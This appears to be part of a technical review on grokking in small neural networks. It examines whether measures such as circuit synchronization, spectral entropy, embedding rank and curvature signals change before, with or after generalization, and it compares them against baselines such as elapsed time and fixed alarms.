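The model fits most training labels almost at once by exploiting chance correlations between the noise and the labels. In one of the paper's settings, with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the norm of the noise weights, ‖w‖, then shrinks as roughly 3(1 − θ), where θ is the fraction of the core feature learned. Test accuracy is only 63% when θ reaches 0.5, against 50% for guessing, and it reaches 95% when θ is 0.83. If the core feature has strength 0.01, θ starts at 0.1 and there is no weight decay, the paper's formulas put θ = 0.5 at about time 1,100 and 95% test accuracy at about time 1,900. A measure that tracked θ exactly would reach its halfway point about 800 time units before test accuracy reached 95%,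 purely because of how accuracy depends on θ.

As the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples, the gap between learning the core to any fixed level and reaching the accuracy target grows much longer than the time needed to learn the core to that level. Weight decay can also prevent the model from ever reaching the target. Near the same limit, θ can approach 1 while ‖w‖ settles at a value b above zero, which holds test accuracy at Φ(1/b). If b is 1, test accuracy stays at 84% even though the model has learned the core completely, so a measure of core learning would finish changing in a run that never grokked by a 95% threshold.

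### One set of activations read in three orders

The basis is the set of patterns a researcher uses to look for structure. Waves over the numbers in their usual order work well for modular addition, but multiplication needs a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers by their exponent, or discrete logarithm, turns multiplication into addition of exponents. A wave that alternates between + and − along this list becomes + + − + − − in numerical order, which looks irregular.

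Sivasankar tested how much this choice affects when structure appears to form inside a network. The experiment used 60 two-layer transformers, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113, trained on 30% of the multiplication questions. For each of 512 hidden units in the first layer, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all questions with the same answer, excluding questions that involve zero. This gave each unit a profile with one number per possible answer. Sivasankar then found the strongest frequency in each profile and counted how many units shared the most common one. The score based on this count is 0 if the units agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they all agree. At the chosen threshold of 0.5, just over half the units have the same strongest frequency.

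Sivasankar computed this score from the same profiles with the answers in discrete-logarithm order, in natural order and in 20 random orders, and averaged the scores from the random orders. The network, its activations, the measure and the threshold stayed the same. The score for discrete-logarithm order crossed the threshold first in all 60 networks, and in 59 when the score had to stay above the threshold for 500 steps.

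The next table compares the timing of each reading's first crossing with that of grokking. The counts are out of the runs in which that reading crossed, and the mean leads are in steps.

| Prime | Discrete-logarithm order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | first in 20 of 20, lead 2,850 | first in 9 of 20, lead −105 | first in 5 of 20, lead −645 |
| 97 | first in 20 of 20, lead 1,745 | first in 3 of 19, lead −789 | first in 0 of 17, lead −1,029 |
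| 113 | first in 15 of 20, lead 890 | first in 0 of 19, lead −1,511 | first in 0 of 19, lead −1,832 |

With the prime 97, the same activity gives a signal before grokking in one order and usually after it in the others. A late signal in natural order would therefore reveal little about when the network became organised. An earlier version of Sivasankar's paper made a related mistake by averaging multiplication activations over questions with the same sum instead of the same product. The signal came late, and the paper wrongly took this as evidence that early organisation was specific to addition.

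### Untrained networks and equal rises

The comparison needs a null, the score expected from a network that has learned nothing. Untrained networks are the right null because they have the same architecture as trained ones and go through the same averaging over questions with the same answer, so a higher score is more likely to reflect training. The 95th percentile among 200 untrained networks was 0.238 in discrete-logarithm order, compared with 0.023 for random noise with the prime 97. A researcher who used noise as the null could therefore report a signal at step 0. The averaging seems to create some structure before any learning. Sivasankar suggests that this is because the averaging itself follows the pattern of multiplication, but did not test the idea.

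The untrained level also depends on the order, and in natural order its 95th percentile was only 0.051. To reach a fixed threshold of 0.5, the score therefore has to rise by 0.45 in natural order but by only 0.26 in discrete-logarithm order, which favours an earlier crossing in the latter. Sivasankar also built an artificial layer in which every unit used the same frequency. It scored 1 in discrete-logarithm order, but typically 0.35 in natural order and 0.40 in random orders, so a perfectly organised layer could fail to cross 0.5 in natural or random order. Trained networks often do cross it eventually, probably because most units have nearly the same profile by the end of training, which looks organised in any order.

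Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison, setting each reading's threshold at its untrained 95th percentile plus the same rise for all readings, from 0.10 to 0.35. The discrete-logarithm reading still came before each alternative in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime and every rise. The smallest rise is the most informative because readings in the wrong orders can easily reach it. With the prime 97 and a rise of 0.10, the natural reading needed to reach only 0.15, yet the discrete-logarithm reading came first in 19 networks and tied in the other. The order of events on multiplication therefore does not depend on the fixed threshold, although part of the gap does.

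The same check overturned the result on another task. Sivasankar also trained networks to combine elements of six groups, including D₁₆, the 32 rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon. With the fixed threshold, the reading in the group's own basis came before the reading in random orders in 18 networks and after it in one. With equal rises, neither reading was reliably first. The measure ignores the simplest kind of component in this group, which held about half of the networks' structure.

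A detail of the calculation can affect the order of events as much as the choice of basis. On one group with 72 elements, most frequencies appear as two mirror-image components of equal strength. An earlier draft ranked the two separately, so rounding errors determined which one each unit counted towards, and an artificial layer whose units agreed perfectly scored 0.52 instead of 1. The measure came before grokking in 6 of 20 runs with that mistake and in 17 of 20 without it. Requiring the score to hold for 500 steps reduced the 17 to 10.

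Some complexity measures, such as spectral entropy, don't require a choice of basis because rotating the coordinates leaves them unchanged. For the same reason, spectral entropy doesn't show whether the directions in use are related to the task. It still has to be compared with an untrained baseline, since it started well below its maximum of 1 in the standard addition runs.

### Converting one lead into different units of time

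Every common unit of training time increases from one step to the next, so changing the unit can't reorder two events in the same run. It does change how large the gap between them looks. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, excluded loss began to rise at epoch 1,400 and test loss began to drop at epoch 9,400. Each epoch was one step on all 3,830 training questions, with three tokens per question, a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 1. The same lead can then take any of these forms:

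| Unit | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 9,400 − 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Fraction of the time to the drop | 8,000 / 9,400 | 85% |
| Fraction of the whole run | 8,000 / 40,000 | 20% |
| Powers of ten | log₁₀(9,400 / 1,400) | 0.83 |
| Tokens seen | 8,000 × 3,830 × 3 | 92 million |
| Steps × ηλ | 8,000 × 0.001 × 1 | 8 |

The two fractions differ because the researchers kept training long after the network had generalized. Stopping at step 20,000 would have doubled the second fraction to 40%. Token counts are useful for comparing runs with different batch sizes, but the 92 million tokens here are the same 3,830 questions repeated 8,000 times. The same count would represent far more information in language-model training, where much of the text is new.

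Multiplying steps by ηλ measures time by how much weight decay has acted. After 8 units, a weight that received no other updates would have shrunk about 3,000-fold. This unit is useful for comparing runs with different settings because the grokking delay often scales roughly with 1/(ηλ).

Two SCAN runs from Xu, both with λ = 1, show how much the unit of time can change the measured lead. At a learning rate (η) of 0.00001, the curvature signal met its onset rule at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, these events occurred at steps 800 and 1,700. The leads are 112,000 and 900 steps, or 97% and 53% of the time to grokking. In units of steps × ηλ, they are nearly equal, at 1.12 and 0.90.

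The signal's lead is longer in slow runs mostly because grokking happens later. Across the 11 SCAN runs with a lead, the onset stayed between steps 700 and 3,000, while the grokking step ranged from 1,700 to 115,000. Xu concludes from the steps and fractions that the signal gives more warning when training is slow, which is when a warning would save most. That is true of computing time, since stopping the slow run at the onset would save 112,000 steps, but it doesn't follow that the signal comes earlier in the learning process.

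The choice of time unit can also change which run has the longer lead. One run with a learning rate of 0.0005 had a lead of 14,500 steps, compared with 112,000 for the slowest run. Multiplying each lead by its run's ηλ gives 7.25 for the first run and 1.12 for the slowest. All these runs had the same weight decay, so comparing them can't show whether ηλ is a better unit than η alone.

Without weight decay, steps × ηλ stays at zero however long training lasts, yet networks can still generalize. Gning and Dohmatob instead use steps × η for their solvable model. On that scale, the curves from ordinary gradient descent closely matched those from their continuous-time equations, including in runs without weight decay. When the learning rate or weight decay changes during training, researchers have to sum η or ηλ over the steps instead of multiplying by the step count.

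### How a log axis hides a gap

On a logarithmic axis, the distance between two events depends on the ratio of their steps. If a plot is 12 centimetres wide and runs from step 1 to step 1,000,000, each factor of ten gets 2 centimetres. If a measure changes at step 900,000 and the network generalizes at step 1,000,000, the lead is 100,000 steps, but the two events are less than a millimetre apart and look simultaneous. The 900 steps between step 100 and step 1,000 take up 2 centimetres.

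The same compression makes a slow rise look abrupt. In the million-step division run of Power and colleagues, nearly all of the rise in test accuracy came after step 100,000, and those 900,000 steps would fill only the last sixth of this plot. A linear axis compresses the early steps instead, so the memorization in the first 1,000 steps would fit into the first thousandth of its width. Researchers can plot both axes, but they need to calculate the lead from the logged steps.

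## What a lead is worth against simple baselines

Anyone can date memorization from a training log, and in each of the nine tasks that Sivasankar studied, it led grokking by more on average than circuit synchronization did, the paper's own measure of agreement among hidden units. A positive lead is therefore weak evidence that a measure is useful for forecasting. The measure also has to add information to what a researcher already knows, such as the training settings, the number of steps elapsed, the memorization step and the losses.

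Synchronization added very little. Its timing correlated only weakly with that of grokking, with a coefficient of 0.18 across all nine tasks pooled. The correlations for single tasks ranged from −0.16 to 0.53, and the highest was not significant after correcting for testing nine tasks.

Sivasankar also compared how much the grokking step and the gap between synchronization and grokking varied across networks. In eight of the nine tasks the gap varied more, so always guessing the average grokking step would have been more accurate than waiting for synchronization and adding the average gap. On one group with 72 elements, the standard deviation was 816 steps for the gap and 208 for the grokking step.

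With T for the grokking step and S for the synchronization step, the spread of the gap is

Var(T − S) = Var(T) + Var(S) − 2 Cov(T, S)

The gap varies less than the grokking step only if the covariance exceeds half of Var(S), which means that a network that synchronizes 100 steps later has to grok more than 50 steps later on average. A weaker relation could still improve a forecast that gave synchronization less weight, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variance in rank.

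### The claims Sivasankar withdrew

The first version of the paper, *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (2026), drew much stronger conclusions from nine runs of modular addition. The units synchronized before grokking in all nine, by 1,722 steps on average. A sign test gave p ≈ 0.004, the chance that a fair coin lands the same way nine times in a row. The paper called its measure the earliest available predictor of the circuit's formation and described synchronization as a causal precursor of grokking.

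The sign test shows only that the lead is positive more often than expected by chance, and memorization also passes it, with 179 out of 179. Sivasankar withdrew the "earliest predictor" claim because memorization comes earlier than synchronization and synchronization predicts the grokking step poorly.

The causal claim about synchronization rested on an experiment that varied weight decay. Sivasankar took a network at step 1,000, when its units had already synchronized, and continued training it with different values of weight decay (λ). It grokked at step 4,000 with λ = 1, at 2,500 with λ = 2 and at 2,000 with λ = 3. This is decent evidence that weight decay controls the remaining delay, but the experiment can't show whether synchronization contributes to grokking because it never manipulated synchronization.

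The significance test for synchronization itself was also flawed. It shuffled the units' strongest frequencies among the units 1,000 times and recomputed the score each time. The score depends only on how many units share the most common frequency, which shuffling can't change, so every shuffle gave the same score apart from rounding errors. The current version compares trained networks with untrained ones instead.

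### A power law that a fixed alarm also produces

Xu offers more than a count of positive leads for the curvature signal. Across learning rates, the lead follows a power law:

lead = C × T_grok^α

On SCAN, the fitted exponent α is 1.18, and the fit explains 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the lead (R² = 0.990). The exponent is also above 1 on Dyck and modular arithmetic. Xu concludes that the lead grows faster than the delay and suggests that this is a universal property of grokking.

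The lead is T_grok minus the onset. When the onset is small compared with T_grok, the lead nearly equals T_grok, so the two are bound to correlate.

Consider an alarm that always fires at step c, whatever the network is doing. Its lead in a run that groks at step t is t − c, and on logarithmic axes the slope of lead against grokking step is

d log(t − c) / d log t = t / (t − c)

This slope is above 1 for every t greater than c. With c = 1,000, it is 2.43 for a run that groks at step 1,700 and 1.01 for one that groks at step 115,000. A single power law fitted across that range must have an exponent between those two values.

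The comparison below applies an alarm fixed at step 1,000 to the eleven SCAN runs in Xu's fit. It is this report's own calculation, as are the later comparisons in this section that start from published grokking steps.

| Learning rate | T_grok | Onset of curvature signal | Lead of curvature signal | Lead of fixed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 115,000 | 3,000 | 112,000 | 114,000 |
| 0.00005 | 14,500 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
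| 0.00005 | 27,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.00005 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6,500 | 700 | 5,800 | 5,500 |
| 0.0001 | 7,000 | 1,700 | 5,300 | 6,000 |
| 0.0001 | 7,200 | 1,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.0005 | 16,000 | 1,500 | 14,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,700 | 800 | 900 | 700 |

A least-squares fit of log lead on log T_grok gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985 for the fixed alarm, almost the same as the curvature signal's 1.18 and 0.990. On Dyck, an alarm fixed at step 500 gives an exponent of 1.10 and an R² of 0.996 across the 15 runs with a listed onset. Xu's Dyck fit uses 14 runs and has an exponent of 1.13 and an R² of 0.908. The fixed alarm follows the power law more closely than the real signal on Dyck because its onset never varies.

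The power law can't show that the curvature signal is informative, but that doesn't prove the signal is uninformative. A fairer test is whether the onset helps predict T_grok. Across the same eleven SCAN runs, the onset step accounts for 56% of the variance in T_grok (with both on logarithmic scales). The learning rate, which is known before training starts, accounts for 71%, and the two together account for 82%. The improvement from adding the onset falls just short of conventional significance (p ≈ 0.06), and all three percentages come from the runs used for the fit. The signal may carry some information about timing, but eleven runs are too few to tell. On Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, the onset came at the same step in all three runs, so it carried no information about their timing.

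### An entropy forecast scored one step before the event

Truong and colleagues went further than most by making an explicit forecast from spectral entropy:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The paper fits the formula to nine runs and forecasts the tenth, repeating this for each run in turn. This design is sound, but the headline error of 3.21% comes from forecasts made one step before grokking, when guessing "at the next step" would be exactly right without any measurement. Even if the last entropy reading came 200 steps before grokking, guessing "now" would give an error of only 1.4% in a run that groks at step 14,360. The paper's 95% interval for a single run, plus or minus 6,000 steps, is a much better guide to the forecast's precision during the plateau.

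The advance warning of 12,370 steps is counted in hindsight from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking step, and a constant guess can also do well by that rule. At the typical starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 remaining steps. Runs start at similar entropies, so the earliest forecasts amount to guessing roughly the average grokking step of 14,360 for every run.

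The five-seed repeat shows how accurate such a guess can be. Those runs grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. Suppose a forecaster predicts each one at step 0, without looking at the network, by taking the median of the other four. The forecast is within 20% in three of the five runs, and under the paper's rule these would count as warnings of 11,300, 12,000 and 12,300 steps.

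Truong and colleagues did compare the entropy gap, H − 0.609, with other predictors of the remaining time. Their comparison has seven entries:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Entropy gap | 0.507 |
| Entropy itself | 0.379 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 |
| Inverse of the weight norm | 0.074 |
| Training error (1 − training accuracy) | −0.074 |
| Rate of change of entropy | −0.119 |
| Rate of change of the weight norm | −0.164 |

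Most of these baselines are weak. A power law in the norm and one in its inverse are the same model with the sign of the exponent reversed, and training accuracy is almost constant after memorization. Elapsed time is not among the baselines, although the remaining time equals T_grok minus elapsed time.

In the five-seed repeat, a single run determines whether elapsed time is a strong or weak baseline. A linear fit on elapsed time explains 89% of the variance in remaining time across the four runs that grokked between steps 9,200 and 12,300. Adding the run that took 26,500 steps cuts this to 12%. Entropy may well beat elapsed time on the original ten runs, especially if some were slow, but its R² of 0.507 is hard to interpret without the elapsed-time result for those runs.

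### Forecasting runs that the formula has not seen

A formula can fit past runs well for reasons that don't carry over to new ones, so the most convincing forecasts are for runs that played no part in the fit. Truong and colleagues do this in their first-passage paper, which forecasts the delay from V_mem, the squared weight norm at memorization:

T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V* is the squared norm at which networks generalize, and κ corrects for AdamW shrinking the weights more slowly than weight decay alone would. The team estimated both constants from runs with one set of hyperparameters, then forecast the delay in 26 runs with other hyperparameters. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Delays differ by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so the formula is roughly as accurate as it can be without accounting for the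 seed.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from measuring the norm. In separate regressions, the learning rate and weight decay each accounted for at least 98% of the variance in delay when the team varied them, while the norm ratio accounted for 8%. A natural baseline is the same formula with a constant in place of the logarithm, which requires only the learning rate and weight decay. If that version forecasts the 26 runs equally well, a researcher could make the forecast before training begins.

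*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) includes the kind of baseline comparison that most grokking papers lack, although its main experiment concerns a different ability, induction. A network performs induction when it continues a repeated passage by copying what came after it the first time. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language containing repeated passages. The proposed indicator that induction would appear was the formation of a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token just before the current one. Induction is known to build on this component.

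Across the 30 runs, the step at which this head formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the step at which induction appeared. A rule based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation. But the median lead was 975 steps for the head and 50 for the loss rule, which in effect detected induction as it arrived. Howe had planned to compare the two on correlation alone and concluded from the tie that this was a mistake. A measure that merely detects the event can have a high correlation, and one that responds to memorization can have a long lead, so Howe now requires both.

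The previous-token head also passes the test that synchronization failed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps, but always 825 to 1,125 steps after the head formed. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the step at which induction appeared in all 15 other runs.

Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training any more networks. It was right for all ten runs of a wider network trained on data with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs in a new language. Later, halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, so a rule that adds 975 steps would have failed. Multiplying the step at which the head formed by about 1.19 worked better, and a forecast range based on that ratio covered all five runs at another new learning rate.

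### Ranking runs at a fixed step

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they predict how long patients will survive from measurements taken at repeated visits. One solution is landmark analysis, which *Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome* describes. The researcher chooses a time in advance, called the landmark, and keeps only the patients who have not yet had the event by then. A model then predicts each remaining patient's future from the measurements available at that time. For grokking, the quantity to estimate is

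P(T_grok > t | T_grok > l, data up to step l)

This is the probability that a run is still ungrokked at step t, given that it was ungrokked at landmark l and everything logged up to l. *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis* uses the same expression for patients.

In an invented example of the test, six runs have identical settings, and the researcher fixes the landmark at step 5,000. In theory, runs with a lower value of the measure should grok sooner.

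| Run | Measure at step 5,000 | T_grok | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 4,000 | excluded |
| B | 0.70 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 0.74 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| D | 0.72 | 12,000 | 7,000 |
| E | 0.75 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| F | 0.77 | none by step 20,000 | more than 15,000 |

Run A has already grokked, so there is nothing left to forecast. Including it would also make the measure look better than it should, because its low value could be a result of generalization. Run F never grokked, but it can still be ranked because it clearly went longer without grokking than the others. The five runs other than A form ten pairs, and the measure orders every pair correctly except C and D. Random guessing would get five pairs right on average. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five runs have at least nine correct pairs, so random guessing would do this well about 4% of the time.

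Elapsed time can't rank the runs in this test because every run has trained for 5,000 steps. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 can't rank them either, since it has fired in all of them. The same is true of memorization time if every run memorizes at the same checkpoint, as in Sivasankar's experiments. If a measure starts at the same value in every run and falls by 0.01 every thousand steps, readings pooled from many steps will correlate with the remaining time because both fall as training proceeds. At a landmark, though, the measure has the same value in every run, so it can't rank them.

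The researcher can repeat the test at other landmarks, each time using only the runs that have not yet grokked. By step 8,000, run B has grokked and drops out, leaving six pairs. Excluding grokked runs matters because the remaining runs differ from the original group. *Harnessing repeated measurements of predictor variables for clinical risk prediction* makes the same point about patients, who tend to have a better outlook if they have already survived longer. If the measure ranks runs correctly at step 8,000 but not at step 2,000, it becomes useful only late in the plateau. A firm result needs many more than five runs, but grokking experiments take little compute, and existing logs of entropy or curvature would be enough for a first attempt.

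Researchers should evaluate training and test loss in the same way. If test loss at step 5,000 also orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, the comparison doesn't show that the new measure predicts any better. A survival model that includes both the measure and loss can then show whether the measure still helps among runs with similar losses.

### Adding to the past of test loss

The Granger test addresses this last question by comparing two forecasts. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a full model, which uses the past of every available series, and a reduced model, which leaves out the past of the candidate. For a complexity measure M and test loss L, with readings every 100 steps and a forecast 1,000 steps ahead, a simple version is

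reduced: L(t + 1,000) = a + b₁L(t) + b₂L(t − 100) + error

full: L(t + 1,000) = a + b₁L(t) + b₂L(t − 100) + c₁M(t) + c₂M(t − 100) + error

The researcher fits each model separately, so a and the b's can differ between them. If the full model has a reliably smaller error, M contains information about future test loss that past test loss doesn't. An improvement in forecasts only 100 steps ahead would give almost no warning.

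Successive readings from one grokking run are nearly identical, so a standard significance test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence. It is safer to fit both models on some runs and compare their errors on others. During the long plateau, test loss is often almost the same 1,000 steps later, so a forecast of no change will usually be close. A measure could therefore predict the drop well and still barely reduce the average error. The researcher can avoid this by forecasting whether a run that hasn't grokked yet will do so within the next 1,000 steps, while keeping past test loss as an input to both models.

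*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* includes a no-change baseline. Its linear model predicted the next state of the network's confidence in the correct answers with a relative error of 0.276 at λ = 1, compared with 0.378 for assuming no change. The model therefore captures some of the short-term movement in confidence, but this result doesn't show that the signal built from the model's errors improves a forecast of when the network will grok.

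*Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns that a shared driver can also produce a positive result. In grokking, the weight norm is an obvious candidate. Adding its past values to both models would show whether M still improves the forecast.

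## Which measures move before, with or after generalization

Papers on grokking report different timings for changes in complexity measures. One reports that weight matrices become low-rank just as generalization begins, while another finds that the rank of the embedding takes more than 10,000 further steps to settle. Both can be right, because a single measure can start to change early, change fastest at the grokking step and settle long afterwards.

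A simple model gives a curve of this kind. Suppose a network has a memorizing part and a generalizing part, and answers new questions correctly once the generalizing part is the stronger. Let r be the variance of the memorizing part divided by that of the generalizing part. If r halves every 1,000 steps and reaches 1 at step 10,000, test accuracy jumps at that step. The memorizing part's share of the total variance changes much more gradually:

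share = r / (1 + r), with r = 2^((10,000 − t) / 1,000)

The share is 90% at step 6,830, 50% at step 10,000, 10% at step 13,170 and 1% at step 16,630. It falls fastest at step 10,000. The measure leads generalization by 3,170 steps if a researcher dates it by the first 10% of its decline, coincides with generalization if they use its steepest point, and lags by 6,630 steps if they wait until 99% of the decline is over.

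Rank, entropy and clustering also combine parts of a network that change at different speeds, so their curves can have a similar shape. Calling a measure leading or lagging therefore makes sense only when the feature of its curve and the setting are specified.

### Rank keeps falling after grokking

The embedding's effective rank is the best-documented example of a measure that finishes changing late. Truong trained two-layer perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, continuing long after most of them had fully generalized. Each run held the overall weight norm at a multiple of the norm that an unconstrained network has when it groks. Truong tested nine multiples for addition and seven for multiplication, with six seeds for each multiple.

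After grokking, the networks took a median of 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication to complete 90% of the remaining fall in rank, about as long as they had taken to grok.

The rank measured at the grokking step is therefore higher than the finished network's rank. Truong reports that it is 3 to 5 times higher, with a median of 3.3, although the rounded figures for individual settings give a wider range, from 2.5 times (10 against 4) to about 7 times (50 against 7). Measuring at the grokking step can also hide differences between networks. On addition, the rank at that step was about 46 when the norm was 1.00 times the reference value and about 48 when it was 1.05 times, so the two settings look equally complex. By the end of training, the rank was still about 42 at 1.00 but had fallen to about 12 at 1.05.

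Truong excludes the 1.00 setting from the lag calculation because its test accuracy levelled off near 99% and never reached 100%. But that accuracy still passed the audit's 90% threshold for grokking, so a network can answer nearly all new questions correctly without a compressed embedding.

The audit makes several checks before it accepts a compression date:

- It flags a run as censored if the rank has not come close enough to its floor before training ends.
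- It excludes settings in which the rank falls by less than a quarter of its value at grokking. At 1.00 the fall was only 9%, so a date for 90% of that fall would be mostly noise.
- It tests whether the floor itself has stopped moving, since some runs with weak weight decay had a late second collapse.

Truong also corrected an earlier conclusion that higher norms go with later compression. With only four or five norm settings per task, the two appeared to be related, with rank correlations of 0.40 on multiplication and 0.95 on addition. With the full set of norms, these fell to 0.18 and 0.29. Higher norms still went with later grokking (0.90 and 0.85), so the compression step does not follow the grokking step at a fixed interval.

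The overstatement also occurs in runs without a fixed norm and on tasks other than modular arithmetic. Under ordinary weight decay, the median rank fell after grokking from 37 to 18 on addition and from 23 to 3 on parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. In a one-layer transformer, the overstatement was smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Truong also cites an independent study by Brown and colleagues, in which the intrinsic dimension of a network's activations rose as generalization began and then fell below its earlier level.

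How much of the fall in rank comes after the grokking step depends heavily on the architecture. Truong compared two transformers that differed only in layer normalization. By the grokking step, 87% of the fall had happened in the model without it, compared with only 25% in the model with it. The comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

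The reason for the effect is unknown. One possible explanation was that layer normalization makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so it can generalize while the embedding is still high-rank. Before testing this, Truong predicted that if it was right, less than 40% of the fall in rank would be complete at grokking in a network with a simpler normalization that removes only the scale of the embedding vectors. The result was 90%, so Truong rejected the explanation.

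Truong presents the audit's lag as a correction to *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024), which says that the drop in validation loss "coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behavior" in the weight matrices. Truong's results rule out a stronger claim, that the network has finished becoming low-rank when it generalizes. They are much weaker evidence about the onset, because the audit measures when the fall in rank ends.

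The networks also differ. Yunis and colleagues largely followed the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, a one-layer transformer without layer normalization. In Truong's transformer of that kind, most of the fall in rank had happened by the grokking step. The two papers are therefore reasonably consistent. In such a network, rank falls mostly before or during generalization, and the rest of the fall takes tens of thousands more steps.

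### Measures that change with test accuracy

Han and colleagues compared two measures in the same runs, using a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. One is neural collapse, in which the activations for all questions with the same answer gather into a tight cluster. They measure it by

NCC = Σ (V_c + V_c′) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where the sum covers all pairs of different answers c and c′. V_c is the scatter of the training examples with answer c around their mean μ_c. Halving every cluster's scatter halves the measure, and doubling the distances between clusters divides it by four, so low values mean strong collapse.

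The other measure is relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the training loss in the last layer with the size of that layer's weights:

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_s,s′)

Here w_s is the s-th row of the weight matrix, the angle brackets are a dot product, and Tr(H_s,s′) adds up the curvature of the loss with respect to rows s and s′. Weighting by the rows keeps the result the same when the neurons are merely rescaled. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution.

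Han and colleagues found that the collapse measure began to fall during memorization and fell sharply when test accuracy rose. Relative flatness stayed high throughout memorization and fell sharply near the start of generalization. The early fall in the collapse measure is unsurprising because the measure uses training examples, and grouping those by answer helps the network fit them.

These timings come from curves averaged over three seeds, with no set rule for deciding when a change begins. If three runs grok at steps 50,000, 80,000 and 120,000, the averaged curve changes in stages, and it can't show whether flatness changed a few hundred steps before or after accuracy in any one run. Han and colleagues write that flatness consistently predicts generalization, but these curves show only that it is a coincident signature.

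Another pair of measures changes in a similar order on images. Manifold capacity measures how easily linear boundaries can separate the activations of different classes. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another, and it stays at its initial values if the network only reweights its initial features. In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) found that capacity rose rapidly at the same time as grokking, whereas the kernel had changed from its initial state well before. The networks were thus already learning new features while test performance was flat. When generalization was not delayed, capacity did not rise this sharply.

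Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found a more gradual change in a closely related measure, the critical dimension. This is the smallest number of random directions onto which the activations can be projected with at least an even chance that the classes remain linearly separable, so it falls as the classes become easier to separate. They measured it in perceptrons and transformers on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on 3 of 40 inputs. When they used training examples, between about 20% and 80% of the total fall came before test accuracy began to rise. When they used test examples, only 5% to 50% did. How far the measure seems to lead generalization can therefore depend on which examples researchers use.

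The image results may differ partly because of how researchers produce grokking on images. Chou and colleagues re-examined an earlier example on handwritten digits that used unusually large initial weights and only 1,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension increased, and a new linear classifier trained on the network's activations became less accurate. The representation was getting worse, so at least some of the later improvement was a recovery. With ordinary initial weights and more data, both the decline and the delay in generalization disappeared. This is a reason not to expect the same timing on images and arithmetic, though it doesn't show that the runs of Zheng and colleagues had the same problem.

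### When the order depends on the task or the date

One measure's timing relative to generalization differs between tasks. At each saved checkpoint, Xu calculates what share of the variance in the weights' path since the start of training lies along a single direction. On Dyck, this share peaked at step 600 in the run with seed 42 and later fell from about 87% to 52%. Xu reports the same order on modular arithmetic, with the fall starting before grokking. On SCAN, the share kept rising through grokking and beyond. Xu suggests that the encoder of the SCAN model settles first and hides later changes in the decoder, but did not test this.

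In the Dyck run, the lead is 2,300 steps if grokking is defined by Xu's rule of sustained 98% accuracy, but zero if it is defined as first reaching 95%, which happened at step 600.

The peak may also result partly from the method. Xu saved these weights every 200 steps, so step 600 is only the fourth snapshot. With so few points, a single direction captures most of the variance even in a random walk. In many dimensions, its expected share is 100% with two snapshots, 75% with three and 68% with four. Concentration can therefore fall without any change in how the network learns. This can't explain the rise on SCAN, so the measure contains some information, but dating the peak requires comparing the measure with its value for a random walk at every snapshot.

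In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), the gap between the second and third main directions of recent weight updates shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 modular-arithmetic runs that grokked, and a comparable decline occurred in only 1 of 24 controls. This separates the groups well, but the calculation compares early training with the period after grokking, so it doesn't show whether the gap shrank before, during or after generalization. Xu's figures for six Dyck and SCAN runs are better evidence of timing, because the gap had already shrunk by a factor of 4.5 to 50 when test accuracy first reached about 95%.

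Xu also measured how much the product of the attention layer's query and key matrices changes when their order is reversed. This quantity falls during training, with a brief stall. Xu counts the stall as a warning because it never came after grokking in the six runs, though in one Dyck run both came at the same step. The stall came at step 600 in all three Dyck runs and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs, although the grokking steps differed. Like memorization in Sivasankar's experiments, it therefore can't be used to predict which run will grok first.

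The gap between the query matrix's two largest singular values began to widen only after grokking and kept growing for thousands of steps. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found that this widening came before grokking.

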